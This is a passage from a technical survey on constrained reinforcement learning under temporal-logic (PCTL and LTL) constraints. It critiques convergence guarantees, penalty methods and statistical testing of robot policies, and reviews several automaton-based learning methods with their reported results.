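Li and Fu do not report the reward that any of the four policies earned, so the experiment does not measure how much the constraint reduces the reward. The satisfaction frequencies cannot show this either, because a policy can meet its requirement and still give up much of the achievable reward, as the delivery robot's policy did.

The margins at the two highest levels, 0.2 and 0.3, may indicate a similar loss. The policy without a requirement reached only 0.157, so both levels required a different policy. If reaching B more often reduces the reward, the best randomized policy would meet each requirement exactly. The computed policies exceeded the requirements by 0.029 and 0.071, perhaps partly because the algorithm estimated the probability from only 100 runs at a time.

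Simulating the four policies from the starting cell would have measured their rewards. On such a small grid, a linear program could also have computed the best achievable reward at each level, with a step counter added to the state for runs that have visited A. Comparing the two would separate the reward lost to the constraint from the reward lost to the approximation.

Li's 2022 thesis repeats both tests with the same counts and adds no new experiment with a PCTL constraint. Its next chapter applies the ADP method to LTL tasks, where the objective is the probability of completing the task and there is no separate reward to balance against it.

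## What the convergence theorem guarantees and what must be tested

Li and Fu also state a convergence theorem for their algorithm. Under four assumptions, the approximate value functions converge with probability one to a local optimum of the constrained program:

1. The step sizes are positive and have an infinite sum, but their squares have a finite sum.
2. The approximate value function is continuously differentiable in the weights $\theta$, and its gradient is locally Lipschitz, so it cannot change arbitrarily fast.
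3. The program has a feasible solution.
4. Sampled runs last at least as long as the formula's deadline or, if it has none, the mixing time of the current policy.

They omit the proof, calling it standard for stochastic programming, and Li omits it again in the thesis.

The thesis adds a theorem on "probabilistic completeness": if an optimal value function exists, the probability that the algorithm finds a solution approaches 1 as the number of sampled runs grows. The two-sentence proof is that the gradient estimates become nearly exact, so gradient descent converges by the first theorem. But even exact gradients lead only to a local optimum, whereas roboticists usually call a planner probabilistically complete if it is almost sure to find a solution whenever one exists. The theorem's condition is also too weak, because every finite discounted MDP has an optimal value function, even if no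 policy meets the constraint.

Local optima can differ greatly in reward. The delivery robot's program has at least two, and the theorem allows convergence to either. One raises the value of "waited" and earns 2.52, while the other raises the value of "delivered" and earns 6.67.

### Feasibility within the chosen features

The third assumption is that some choice of weights satisfies the Bellman inequalities and also produces a policy that meets the constraint. This depends on the program as well as the MDP. Suppose the only feature is a constant, so that all states have the same value $\theta$. Changing $\theta$ then changes the value of every action equally, so at a temperature of 1 the robot keeps its unconstrained crash probability of 0.197 whatever the weight. The program is infeasible, although always taking the long route would meet the limit of 0.05. A feasibility check that maximises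 safety over all policies would not detect this.

Even a separate parameter for each state is not enough for some formulas. A softmax policy gives every available action a positive probability. If the robot must never crash, it has to wait with probability 1, which the policy only approaches as the value of "waited" goes to infinity. The program then has no feasible solution, and the weights may grow forever.

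Chow and colleagues prove a similar theorem for their policy-gradient method and explicitly rule out this behaviour. If an update takes the parameters outside a bounded set, their algorithm moves them back. They also assume that every run ends within a fixed number of steps under every policy. In their proof, they treat the updates as a noisy approximation of a continuous-time system, show that this system settles at a stationary point, and show that this point is a local saddle point of the Lagrangian. Li and Fu neither restrict the weights to a bounded set nor argue that the weights stay bounded.

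### How the search can stall outside the constraint

The search may never reach a feasible solution even if one exists. Suppose a robot must pass a pillar, and a single parameter steers it to the left or right. The lowest crash probability is 0.08 on the left and 0.01 on the right, and steering between the two makes a collision with the pillar likely. A search that starts on the left can get stuck at the best left-hand path, because every small change from it makes crashes more likely. If the limit on crash probability is 0.05, this path violates it, but raising the penalty for violations only makes the search less likely to leave the path, since small changes increase the violation.

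This is a general difficulty with non-convex constraints. *Ghost Penalties in Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (2017) notes that finding any feasible point essentially requires minimizing the violation globally, so its method converges either to a stationary point of the original problem or to an infeasible point where the violation is stationary. Li, Cui and Wang (2026), in *MoSSP*, make the same distinction for constraints $c(x)=0$ with two solution concepts. The stronger one requires $c(x)$ to be small. The weaker one requires only that $\nabla c(x)\,c(x)$, the gradient of half the squared violation, be small, and this gradient can vanish while the violation remains large.

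The delivery robot's program shows a milder form of stalling. If all end states start with a value of 0 and the Bellman inequalities always hold exactly, the robot crashes with probability 0.197, which is 0.147 above the limit. Raising the value of "delivered" slightly increases the objective by 1.80 per unit but reduces the crash probability by only 0.00057 per unit. The change is therefore worthwhile only if the penalty weight on excess crash probability is above about 3,190. For "waited", the weight would have to be above about 114,000.

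With the settings from the constrained grid-world test, an initial penalty of 500 and a growth factor of 1.1, the weight on constraint violation would be 73 in the first round and 341 in the fourth. The search would stay at the infeasible starting point until the weight passed 3,190 in round 18. The algorithm decides when to stop from the gradient and the number of rounds, not from the violation, so it could return this infeasible policy.

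Theorems for non-convex problems therefore include conditions missing from the four assumptions. *Inexact Proximal-Point Penalty Methods for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization* (2019) requires either a non-singularity condition on the constraints or a feasible starting point. *Penalty methods for a class of non-Lipschitz optimization problems* (2014) uses a known feasible point to guarantee that every limit of the search is feasible.

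A known feasible point helps by limiting how much the search can violate the constraints. Suppose the point's objective is at most 50 above the lowest possible value, and the search only accepts points whose penalised objective is no higher than the feasible point's. With a penalty of $\frac{\nu}{2}H^2$, the violation $H$ is then at most $\sqrt{100/\nu}$, which is 0.01 when $\nu$ is one million. A planner could look for a feasible point by first maximising safety, if its features can represent a safe policy.

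### Constraints written as positive parts

Li and Fu's constraints, which set the average violations $G$ and $H$ to zero, have the same feasible solutions as the original inequalities. However, the usual conditions for multipliers no longer apply. Slater's condition requires a point that satisfies the constraints by some margin, but $G$ and $H$ are averages of positive parts, so they cannot be negative.

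The effect of a penalty depends on whether it squares the positive part. As calculated earlier for the delivery robot's choice of route, a linear penalty on the excess crash probability $e$ is exact, meaning that it removes the excess once the multiplier is above 22.2, the slope of the frontier. With a squared penalty $\frac{\nu}{2}e^2$, the best choice is $e=22.2/\nu$. The excess is 0.044 for $\nu=500$ and 0.0044 for $\nu=5{,}000$, and it stays positive for every finite $\nu$.

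The squared penalty fails because its slope is zero at the limit, where the reward's slope is still positive. *Penalty methods to compute stationary solutions in constrained optimization problems* (2022) describes this as a common situation, in which the stationary points of the penalised problem are infeasible for every finite penalty.

The augmented Lagrangian combines both penalties. It starts with a multiplier of zero, so the first round applies only the squared penalty and leaves an excess of 0.044. The update then raises the multiplier by $500\times0.044=22.2$, which is just enough to remove the excess in the next round.

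The positive part that provides this advantage also has a kink at zero, exactly where the solution lies if the constraint is binding. The second assumption makes the approximate value function smooth, but not the function that the algorithm minimises, so a proof would need to handle the kink.

### Finite batches and finite steps

None of the four assumptions concerns the number of runs in a batch, although this number affects the estimated violation. Suppose a probability is exactly at its limit of 0.8. With 100 runs, the estimate has a standard error of 0.04 and is too high about as often as it is too low. The algorithm treats a high estimate as a violation and a low one as zero violation, so the average estimated violation is 0.016 instead of 0. With a penalty of 500, the multiplier rises by about 8 per round even though the policy meets the constraint.

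This bias makes the policy more cautious than necessary, which can reduce its reward. Chow and colleagues avoid it in their multiplier update by keeping the sign of the difference, so high and low estimates cancel out on average.

The printed step-size rule shrinks the steps too fast to satisfy the first assumption, so the search can stop far from a minimum. For example, if the algorithm used this rule to minimise $(\theta-10)^2/2$, starting from $\theta=0$ with a first step size of 0.1, the weight would settle at about 2.5, although the minimum is at 10. It would appear to have converged because the steps had become tiny.

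The superscript $k$ may instead count outer rounds, as it does elsewhere in the paper. The step size would then stay constant within each inner loop, and sampling noise would keep moving the weights around.

With the corrected rule, $\eta^k=0.1/k$, the weight converges to 10 in this example but is only about 7.6 after a million steps. A limit theorem does not bound the error that remains when the algorithm stops, and the weights may pass through infeasible values on the way to a feasible limit. The policy that the agent will use therefore needs its own test.

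### Testing a finished policy

A test simulates the fixed policy many times and counts failures. If the true probability of failure is $p$, the observed frequency in $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p=0.2$ and $n=100$, this is 0.04, so observed frequencies between 0.12 and 0.28 are unsurprising.

The simplest test for a small failure rate allows no failures. If a policy fails with probability 0.01, the probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n=299$. So 299 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

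Estimating a probability to within a fixed error usually takes more runs. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 18,445 runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval instead. This interval uses the exact distribution of the number of failures and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

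| Aim, with 95% confidence | Method | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | No failures allowed | 59 |
| Failure rate below 1% | No failures allowed | 299 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | No failures allowed | 2,995 |
| Estimate within 0.01 | Clopper–Pearson | 9,701 |
| Estimate within 0.01 | Hoeffding | 18,445 |

A policy that meets the constraint can still fail the test. If its failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. It would be more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few failures.

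The delivery robot's best policy is harder to certify because its crash probability is exactly at the limit of 0.05. A test with 95% confidence passes such a policy at most 5% of the time, however many runs it uses. The designer could aim for a crash probability of 0.04 instead, which reduces the reward by about 0.22. A test of roughly 4,600 runs would then have a 95% chance of confirming that the crash probability is below 0.05.

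If the constraint applies to several starting states, each needs its own test. Suppose there are 50 states, and the designer wants 95% confidence in all 50 results together. Allowing each test an error probability of 0.1% is sufficient. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% then requires 688 runs without a failure from each state, or 34,400 in total.

#### Methods that give false confidence

Some common confidence intervals are less reliable than their stated confidence level suggests. The textbook normal interval estimates the standard error from the observed failure rate, so if a test has no failures, the estimated error is zero and the interval contains only zero. A policy that fails 2% of the time would produce this false result in 36% of tests with 50 runs.

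It is also unsound to check the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough, even with the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the interval's width depends on the results so far. In a survey of tools, Budde and colleagues found that only two of ten used a sound method by default when the user specified the desired error instead of the number of runs.

Expected-cost constraints add another difficulty because a rare but very high-cost outcome can dominate the average. In one model with such an outcome, a nominal 95% confidence interval, computed from 500 runs using the normal approximation, contained the true average only about 39% of the time. A sound test therefore needs an upper bound on the cost of a single run.

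Li and Fu's finite penalty for missing a deadline provides such a limit, but a large penalty means that testing takes many runs. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of runs needed is proportional to the square of the range of possible costs. In the earlier example with 44 steps that cost 1 each, estimating the average cost to within 1 takes about 38,000 runs if the penalty is 100, and about two million if it is 1,000. For tests with a fixed number of runs, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. Its interval, computed from the whole distribution of observed costs, is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide.

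#### Why the test needs fresh runs

The runs used in training cannot be used to test the policy, because the algorithm chose the policy based on them. Suppose the algorithm considers 20 policies that each fail with probability 0.06, and simulates each one 100 times. There is a 69% chance that at least one policy fails at most twice. That policy appears to meet a limit of 0.05 comfortably, although all 20 exceed it. Training is likely to favour policies that were lucky in this way.

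Repeated testing creates the same problem. If the designer retrains a failed policy until a version passes, that version may have passed by luck. The designer can plan for several attempts by making each test stricter. If each of five tests has an error probability of 1%, the overall error probability is at most 5%, but each test then needs 459 runs without a failure, instead of 299, to show a failure rate below 1%.

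The 20,000 fresh evaluation runs are enough to resolve the smallest margin in the grid-world test, 0.011, even with Hoeffding's conservative inequality, which gives an error of at most 0.0096 with 95% confidence. The 100 runs in a training batch would not have been enough, because their standard error is about 0.03.

### What no finite amount of data can guarantee

A test of "never crash" has to stop each run at some point, and the robot may crash later. Learning has the same difficulty. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an agent can learn a nearly optimal policy for an LTL formula, with high probability and from a limited number of samples, if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a run satisfies the formula. The limit on samples may depend on the size of the model,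 the permitted error and the permitted probability of failure, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

Their proof uses two models that look the same until a rare event occurs. The agent starts in state $g$ and has two actions. One leads to the goal with probability $p$, the other leads to a trap with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent stays in $g$. The two models differ only in which action leads to the goal. Always choosing the right action reaches the goal with certainty, but until the agent leaves $g$ for the first time, it can only guess which action is right. To find a nearly optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$ in both models, it needs at least

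$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. For $\delta=0.05$, this is 230 samples if $p=0.01$ and about 23,000 if $p=0.0001$. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no finite number is enough for every model.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on this example with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, and the algorithms needed more samples as $p$ fell.

The theorem concerns maximising the probability of success, but the same example applies to a hard constraint. If the agent must reach the goal with probability at least 0.95, no single policy is feasible in both models. By contrast, the formula in Li and Fu's grid-world test has a 14-step deadline, so this result does not rule out a guarantee for it.

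Their algorithm uses known transition probabilities, so it could also distinguish the two models. The fourth assumption would still be demanding, because with $p=0.0001$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, each run in this example would need to last about 46,000 steps.

Yang and colleagues describe several ways to obtain a weaker or conditional guarantee. The designer can add a deadline or accept whatever error bound the algorithm has reached when time runs out, even if that bound is too wide to be useful. The designer can also assume a known lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities.

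Such a bound may still have little practical use. Budde and colleagues use it to calculate how long runs must be for a sound estimate of an expected reward. For a chain with five states, a smallest transition probability of 0.05, rewards of at most 1 per state and a permitted error of 1, their worst-case formula gives a run-length limit of more than 500 million steps.

#### Optimal after an unknown number of stages

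An algorithm can still be certain to succeed eventually. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that maximises the probability of reaching a target without being given the smallest transition probability. The method works in stages. In stage $k$, it assumes that every nonzero transition probability is at least $1/2^k$, and sets both the permitted error and the permitted probability of failure to the same value. It then simulates the system, builds a partial model, calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target, and extracts a deterministic memoryless policy.

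The guess is eventually low enough to be correct. Later, the permitted error falls below the gap between the best deterministic memoryless policies and the next best, so any policy within that error is optimal. From then on, stage $k$ fails with probability at most $1/2^k$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and every policy after some finite stage is optimal.

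This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the user does not know when that stage has arrived. Palasamudram and colleagues give a lower bound on the gap between policies, but the bound can be extremely small. For a model with 10 states, four actions and transition probabilities in multiples of 0.1, it is about $10^{-110}$, and the permitted error would fall below it only at stage 366.

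Practical results were much better. On nine standard benchmarks, the success probability of the learned policies settled at a median of stage 2. In the Dining Philosophers benchmark, where several processes compete for shared resources, the algorithm found an optimal policy long before its bounds on the success probability were tight enough to confirm that the policy was optimal. Those bounds began to converge only around stage 16.

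The method could help establish whether a probability requirement can be met, but it does not maximise a separate reward under that requirement. It also explores by taking random actions, so it does not keep the agent safe during learning.

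## Tasks that need memory of what has been done

Many tasks require events to happen in a certain order. Suppose a robot must visit region A and then region B, without entering region C. Its best action depends on whether it has already visited A, which its position alone does not determine. PCTL can describe this task only in stages with separate bounds, as in $P_{\ge 0.9}[\neg C\,\mathsf{U}\,(A\wedge P_{\ge 0.9}[\neg C\,\mathsf{U}\,B])]$. LTL has the same temporal operators but no probability operator, so it can nest them directly:

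$$\varphi=\neg C\,\mathsf{U}\,\big(A\wedge(\neg C\,\mathsf{U}\,B)\big).$$

A single bound, such as $P_{\ge 0.9}[\varphi]$, then covers the whole task.

### From a formula to a product MDP

This formula belongs to syntactically co-safe LTL, a fragment in which any run that satisfies a formula does so within finitely many steps. *Topological Approximate Dynamic Programming under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Li and Fu, 2019) uses this fragment. The fragment has no "always" operator, so "never C" has to be replaced with "no C until B". Once the robot reaches B, it has completed the task and may enter C.

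Every co-safe formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, which reads the labels of each state the robot enters and updates its own state to record progress. If the three regions do not overlap, the automaton for $\varphi$ needs four states. The automaton's state does not change when the robot enters a cell outside the regions.

| Progress so far | On entering A | On entering B | On entering C |
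|---|---|---|---|
| start | A visited | start | failed |
| A visited | A visited | done | failed |
| done | done | done | done |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

The product MDP pairs each state $s$ of the original model with an automaton state $q$. In Li's thesis, its transition probabilities are

$$P\big((s',q')\mid(s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if } q'=\delta(q,L(s')),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

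where $L(s')$ is the set of labels of the next state and $\delta$ is the automaton's update rule. A memoryless policy in the product MDP can choose different actions in the same place, depending on the robot's progress.

Suppose a hall lies between A and B, and the robot slips into C with probability 0.01 each time it leaves the hall. A robot that tracks its progress goes to A, returns, and goes to B, so it succeeds with probability $0.99^2\approx 0.980$. The best memoryless policy chooses each direction with probability 0.5 and succeeds with probability 0.961. If the required probability is 0.97, only the robot that tracks its progress can meet it.

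In the product MDP, the requirement $P_{\ge p}[\varphi]$ becomes $P_{\ge p}[\mathsf{F}\,\text{done}]$. This is a bound on the probability of reaching a target, so we can translate it into an expected-cost constraint as before.

The product multiplies the number of states by the size of the automaton. With four automaton states, the warehouse model grows from 1.6 million states to 6.4 million. Tasks with many regions to visit in any order need far larger automata.

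### Solving the task from the end backward

Li and Fu give a reward of 1 for entering "done" and 0 otherwise, so the expected undiscounted reward is the probability of completing the task. Such a sparse reward gives a sampling method little guidance if the initial policy rarely completes the task.

The topological method uses the automaton to divide the problem into stages. An automaton state $q$ depends on $q'$ if some action can move the automaton from $q$ to $q'$. The method groups states that depend on one another, arranges the groups in levels, and solves the levels in order from the end of the task to the beginning. At each level, it minimises the weighted sum of approximate values subject to the softmax Bellman inequality, keeping the values from levels already solved fixed. Each automaton state has its own feature weights.

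In the example with A, B and C, every automaton state forms its own group. The method first solves for the values in "A visited", using the known value of "done". It then solves for "start", where entering A is worth the value just computed for that cell in "A visited". Runs that reach A are therefore useful even if they never reach B.

The 2019 paper's rule for forming levels can give the wrong order. It places a group in the next level if the group depends on any group in the level below. Suppose a robot must reach a goal, but if it enters region D first, it must visit A and then B instead. The starting state depends directly on "done", so the rule puts it in level 1. But it also depends on "A still to visit", which is in level 2 and has no values yet when level 1 is solved. Li corrects this in the thesis by placing a group only after all the other groups it depends on.

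The softmax operator causes another difficulty because it adds a bonus for random action. In Li and Fu's test, with a temperature of 2, a discount factor of 0.9 and four actions, this bonus can reach 27.7, which would far outweigh a reward of 1. Li and Fu therefore raise the reward for completing the task to 60, but completing it with certainty in eight steps is still worth only $60\times0.9^8\approx 25.8$, less than the largest possible bonus.

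Discounting also changes the objective. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.8 in five steps has a discounted success probability of 0.47, while one that succeeds with probability 0.99 in ten steps has 0.35. The method would rank the first policy higher, even without the softmax bonus.

#### Backups, running time and success rates

The test used a grid world in which the robot had to avoid obstacles and visit either A, C and a goal or B, D and the goal, in the order listed. The automaton states "A visited" and "B visited" formed one group, because a robot that enters B before C switches to the other sequence and can later switch back. Li compared the method with ordinary value iteration and with topological value iteration, which uses the same ordering but stores a table of values. A backup is one Bellman update of one state.

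| Grid | Measure | Value iteration | Topological value iteration | Topological ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | Backups | 64,620 | 59,636 | not applicable |
| 10 by 10 | Seconds | 11.52 | 7.09 | 135.96 |
| 20 by 20 | Backups | 280,620 | 258,836 | not applicable |
| 20 by 20 | Seconds | 222.56 | 103.21 | 1,117.59 |

The ordering reduced backups by about 8%, and running time by 38% on the small grid and 54% on the large one. Fewer backups can account for only a small part of the time saved, and Li does not explain the rest.

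Topological ADP was about 12 times slower than ordinary value iteration on the small grid and 5 times slower on the large one. Its running time grew more slowly with grid size, so it might become faster on much larger grids, but two sizes are too few to establish this. The features were centred one cell apart, so the test used roughly as many weights as a table would have values and did not show the main advantage of approximation.

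Li also simulated 500 runs from each of two starting points. From the first, the approximate policy reached the goal in 66.2% of runs, compared with 86.8% for topological value iteration, so it failed about two and a half times as often. From the second, where the robot had only the goal left to visit, the figures were 80% and 88.6%. Both gaps are several times larger than sampling error would explain, though Li calls the difference insignificant. The gap may be larger from the first starting point because the method passes errors from later stages back to earlier ones.

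Topological ADP maximises only the discounted probability of completing the task, so a delivery robot using it would have no reason to choose a more profitable route unless it also raised that probability. The ordering could still help with a constrained problem, because a planner could also solve the Lagrangian for a fixed multiplier by working backward from the end of the task.

### Maximising discounted reward when the task must succeed

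Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, keep the reward and the task separate. Their problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr{}^{\pi}(\varphi)=1,$$

where $\pi$ is a deterministic memoryless policy in the product MDP. The constraint requires success with probability one, so the method does not cover a bound such as 0.95.

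The formula $\varphi$ can be any LTL formula, including one for a never-ending task such as "keep visiting A and B, and never enter C". Such a task has no final step for a finite automaton to detect. Kalagarla and colleagues therefore use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts a run that takes certain accepting transitions infinitely often. The automaton is deterministic apart from one optional jump, whose timing the agent chooses. For "eventually stay at the dock forever", the agent makes the jump when it intends to stay, and leaving the dock afterwards counts as failure.

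To turn this condition into a reachability problem, they add an absorbing state $g$ and redirect each accepting transition to it with a small probability, such as 0.01. A run that keeps using accepting transitions then reaches $g$ with probability one. Conversely, a memoryless policy that reaches $g$ with probability one satisfies the formula with probability one. At lower probabilities, the probability of reaching $g$ can exceed the probability of satisfying the formula, because a run that uses one accepting transition and then fails still has a 1% chance of reaching $g$.

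#### Two ways of counting visits

The reward is discounted but the constraint is not, so the two need different occupation measures. The constraint uses the expected number of visits $x(s,a)$ from the earlier linear program for several probability bounds, here in the model with $g$ added. The reward uses a discounted count:

$$y(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a).$$

The reward is a linear function of $y$. Using $y$ for the constraint as well would understate the probability of completing the task late in a run.

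Both measures must come from the same policy, which requires

$$\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}=\frac{y(s,a)}{\sum_b y(s,b)}$$

in every state the policy visits. This equation is not linear. Kalagarla and colleagues avoid it with a binary variable for each state–action pair, which is 1 if the policy selects that action and 0 otherwise. At most one variable per state may be 1, and both $x$ and $y$ must be zero for actions that are not selected. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which in general is much harder to solve than an ordinary linear program.

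If some policy satisfies the formula with probability one, the program is feasible and its solution is the best deterministic memoryless policy in the product MDP. Such policies are enough to satisfy the formula, but they can earn much less reward than policies that use memory or randomness. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it works at a station and must eventually leave to complete its task, after which it earns nothing. A deterministic memoryless policy must either stay forever, which violates the constraint, or leave at once and earn 0. A robot that works for 50 steps before leaving earns a discounted reward of 9.95. A memoryless policy that leaves with probability 0.01 at each step earns 9.08 and also completes the task with probability one.

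In this example, the discounted reward conflicts with the undiscounted task. The robot always earns slightly more by leaving one step later, but it violates the constraint if it never leaves. So no policy is optimal, even with unlimited memory.

#### The nursery test

In the main test, a robot on a grid had to check on a baby repeatedly and return to its charger after each visit, while always avoiding a danger zone. If it stayed beside the baby for more than one step, it had to notify an adult. The automaton had 57 states, so a grid of only 20 cells produced 1,140 product states. The program had 4,560 binary variables and took less than ten minutes to solve.

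On a grid of 100 cells, the program had 22,800 binary variables. Solving it took 46 seconds with a reward of 10 at the baby's location and 5,092 seconds with a reward of 50. The running time therefore depends heavily on the rewards as well as the size of the model. Kalagarla and colleagues do not report the best reward without the constraint, so the test does not measure how much the task reduced the reward.

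### Automaton Constrained Q-Learning

Exact methods become impractical when a robot has continuous positions and speeds. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) combines a task automaton with neural networks. For each automaton state, the algorithm derives the safety condition from the transitions after which the task can no longer succeed, and the subgoals from the remaining transitions. The safety condition can therefore change during the task, as when a region is forbidden only until the robot reaches its first goal.

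One network estimates future reward, and the robot earns 1 for each step near the final goal. Because this reward is sparse, the algorithm also uses hindsight experience replay, which learns from failed runs by treating places the robot reached as if they had been its subgoals.

A second network estimates the lowest safety margin in the rest of the run. The margin $c$ is positive when the safety condition holds and negative when it fails. The network learns from the target

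$$\gamma_c\min\{c(s,a),\,Q^c(s',\pi(s'))\}+(1-\gamma_c)\,c(s,a),$$

where $Q^c$ is its current estimate and $\gamma_c$ approaches 1 during training. The robot then chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated lowest margin is positive.

The formal constraint requires the expected lowest margin to be positive, which does not bound the probability of a violation. If the lowest margin is 1 in 60% of runs and −1 in the other 40%, the average is 0.2, so the policy satisfies the constraint but is unsafe in 40% of runs.

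Manganaris and colleagues prove that, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the two estimates converge to their optimal values with probability one if three step sizes shrink at suitably different rates. The proof does not cover neural networks in a continuous environment, or a policy taken after finite training.

#### Success rates

The tests used a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. Each policy trained for five million steps, and the results average five training runs with 16 test episodes each. The table gives success rates on the three tasks with a safety condition, first for Automaton Constrained Q-Learning and then for the Logical Options Framework, an earlier method that learns a separate policy for each subgoal and penalises unsafe steps.

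| Task | Point mass | Quadcopter | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal and always avoid a region | 100% / 0% | 95% / 15% | 85% / 8.8% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach a second | 60% / 0% | 97.5% / 0% | 87.5% / 0% |
| Keep moving between two goals and always avoid a region | 62.5% / 0% | 82.5% / 0% | 77.5% / 0% |

The older method was competitive on tasks without a forbidden region. For two goals in sequence, it succeeded in 98.8% of the point-mass episodes, compared with 83.8% for the new method.

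The 60% figure has a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points across the five training runs, which is possible only if three of the policies always succeeded and two always failed. The average is therefore a poor estimate of any one policy's success rate, and a designer would have to test each policy separately.

When Manganaris and colleagues had the algorithm represent safety as a discounted sum of costs instead of the lowest margin, average success on tasks with safety conditions fell from 75.4% to 4.6%.

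They also trained a policy for a robot arm that had to reach three points in a storage cabinet without touching the wall or table. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 17%. They then used it on a real arm.

### Proximal policy optimization with LTL costs

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. Its method, PPO-LTL, runs an automaton for each rule alongside the agent. When the agent breaks a rule, the automaton produces a cost, with higher weights for more serious violations. PPO-LTL adjusts a multiplier for each rule, much as Chow and colleagues' method does, but it limits an expected discounted cost instead of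 the probability that a run's total cost reaches a threshold. A policy can therefore break rules and still meet the limit if the violations are rare, happen late in a run, or have low weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions in CARLA, a driving simulator, with cost limits of 0.02 and 0.1. They compared these versions with ordinary PPO and with PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier but no temporal logic. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs.

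| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.02 | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| PPO-LTL, limit 0.1 | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |

The stricter version had a 45% lower collision rate than ordinary PPO, but with three training runs and such large variation, the difference could be due to chance. The looser version's improvement in route completion is much clearer. The collision figures are also hard to interpret because the stricter version averaged 154.3 collisions and ordinary PPO averaged 8.0, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain how this fits with the lower rate.

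The stricter version also had an average cost of 0.25, which is more than ten times its limit if the cost and the limit are on the same scale. The looser version's average cost was 0.08, which is within its limit.

In ZonesEnv, a simpler simulation in which a robot moves among coloured zones, the two tested versions of PPO-LTL hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 3.7% for ordinary PPO. Their rewards were 17.86 and 18.61, close to ordinary PPO's 17.95. PPO-Lagrangian earned 23.23 but had a temporal-logic violation cost of 56.98. Zhang and colleagues do not report this cost for PPO-LTL here, so the comparison does not show how much its temporal rules reduce reward.

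The convergence theorem for PPO-LTL bounds the average size of two quantities that are zero at a stationary point, but it does not guarantee that the final policy meets the constraint. The quantity for the constraint can never exceed the largest possible difference between the cost and its limit, and the bound includes a term of about that size that does not shrink with more training. PPO-LTL may reduce violations in practice, but neither the theorem nor the tests show that it keeps them below a required level.

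### When the task is impossible

All these methods assume that the robot can complete its task. *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot that must keep visiting A and B although obstacles surround B. No policy satisfies the formula, so a hard constraint gives the planner no basis for choosing among policies. Cai and colleagues treat the formula as a soft constraint and look for a policy that violates it as little as possible.

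They do this with a relaxed product MDP. In each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and the labels that the automaton reads, which may differ from the true ones. The automaton can then record a visit to B that never happened. The violation cost is the smallest number of labels that would have to change to allow the automaton's transition, so a false visit to B has a violation cost of 1. The automaton's acceptance condition can always be met in the relaxed product, and a run satisfies the original formula if and only if it meets that condition with zero violation cost.

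The agent receives a reward for reaching accepting states, minus $\beta$ times the violation cost. Cai and colleagues prove that suitable parameters make acceptance in the relaxed product the first priority and a low violation cost the second. They recommend a large $\beta$ within the range the proof allows. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. In a finite model, Q-learning converges with probability one under standard conditions on the step sizes.

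Their definition of a feasible task is also much weaker than a hard constraint. They call a task feasible if some policy completes it with positive probability, so a task with a 1% chance of success qualifies.

Counting wrong labels can also treat very different violations as equal. Suppose the only way from A to B passes through one cell of C, the region the robot must avoid. Entering C while the automaton reads "not C" counts as one wrong label, and so does skipping B while the automaton records a visit. If C is a restricted area, entering it may be dangerous, while skipping B may be merely inconvenient.

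Cai and colleagues suggest splitting such a task into two parts with parallel automata. The ordinary product MDP enforces the hard part, such as avoiding C, while the relaxed product allows violations of the soft part, such as visiting B. The robot would then keep visiting A and skip B, without entering C.

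## Keeping the constraint satisfied during learning

The learning methods described so far try many policies before settling on one, and some of these violate the constraint. Violations are harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning in a real warehouse can crash long before it has a good policy. A designer can use a shield instead of penalising violations. A shield restricts the robot's choices so that every policy it tries is feasible.

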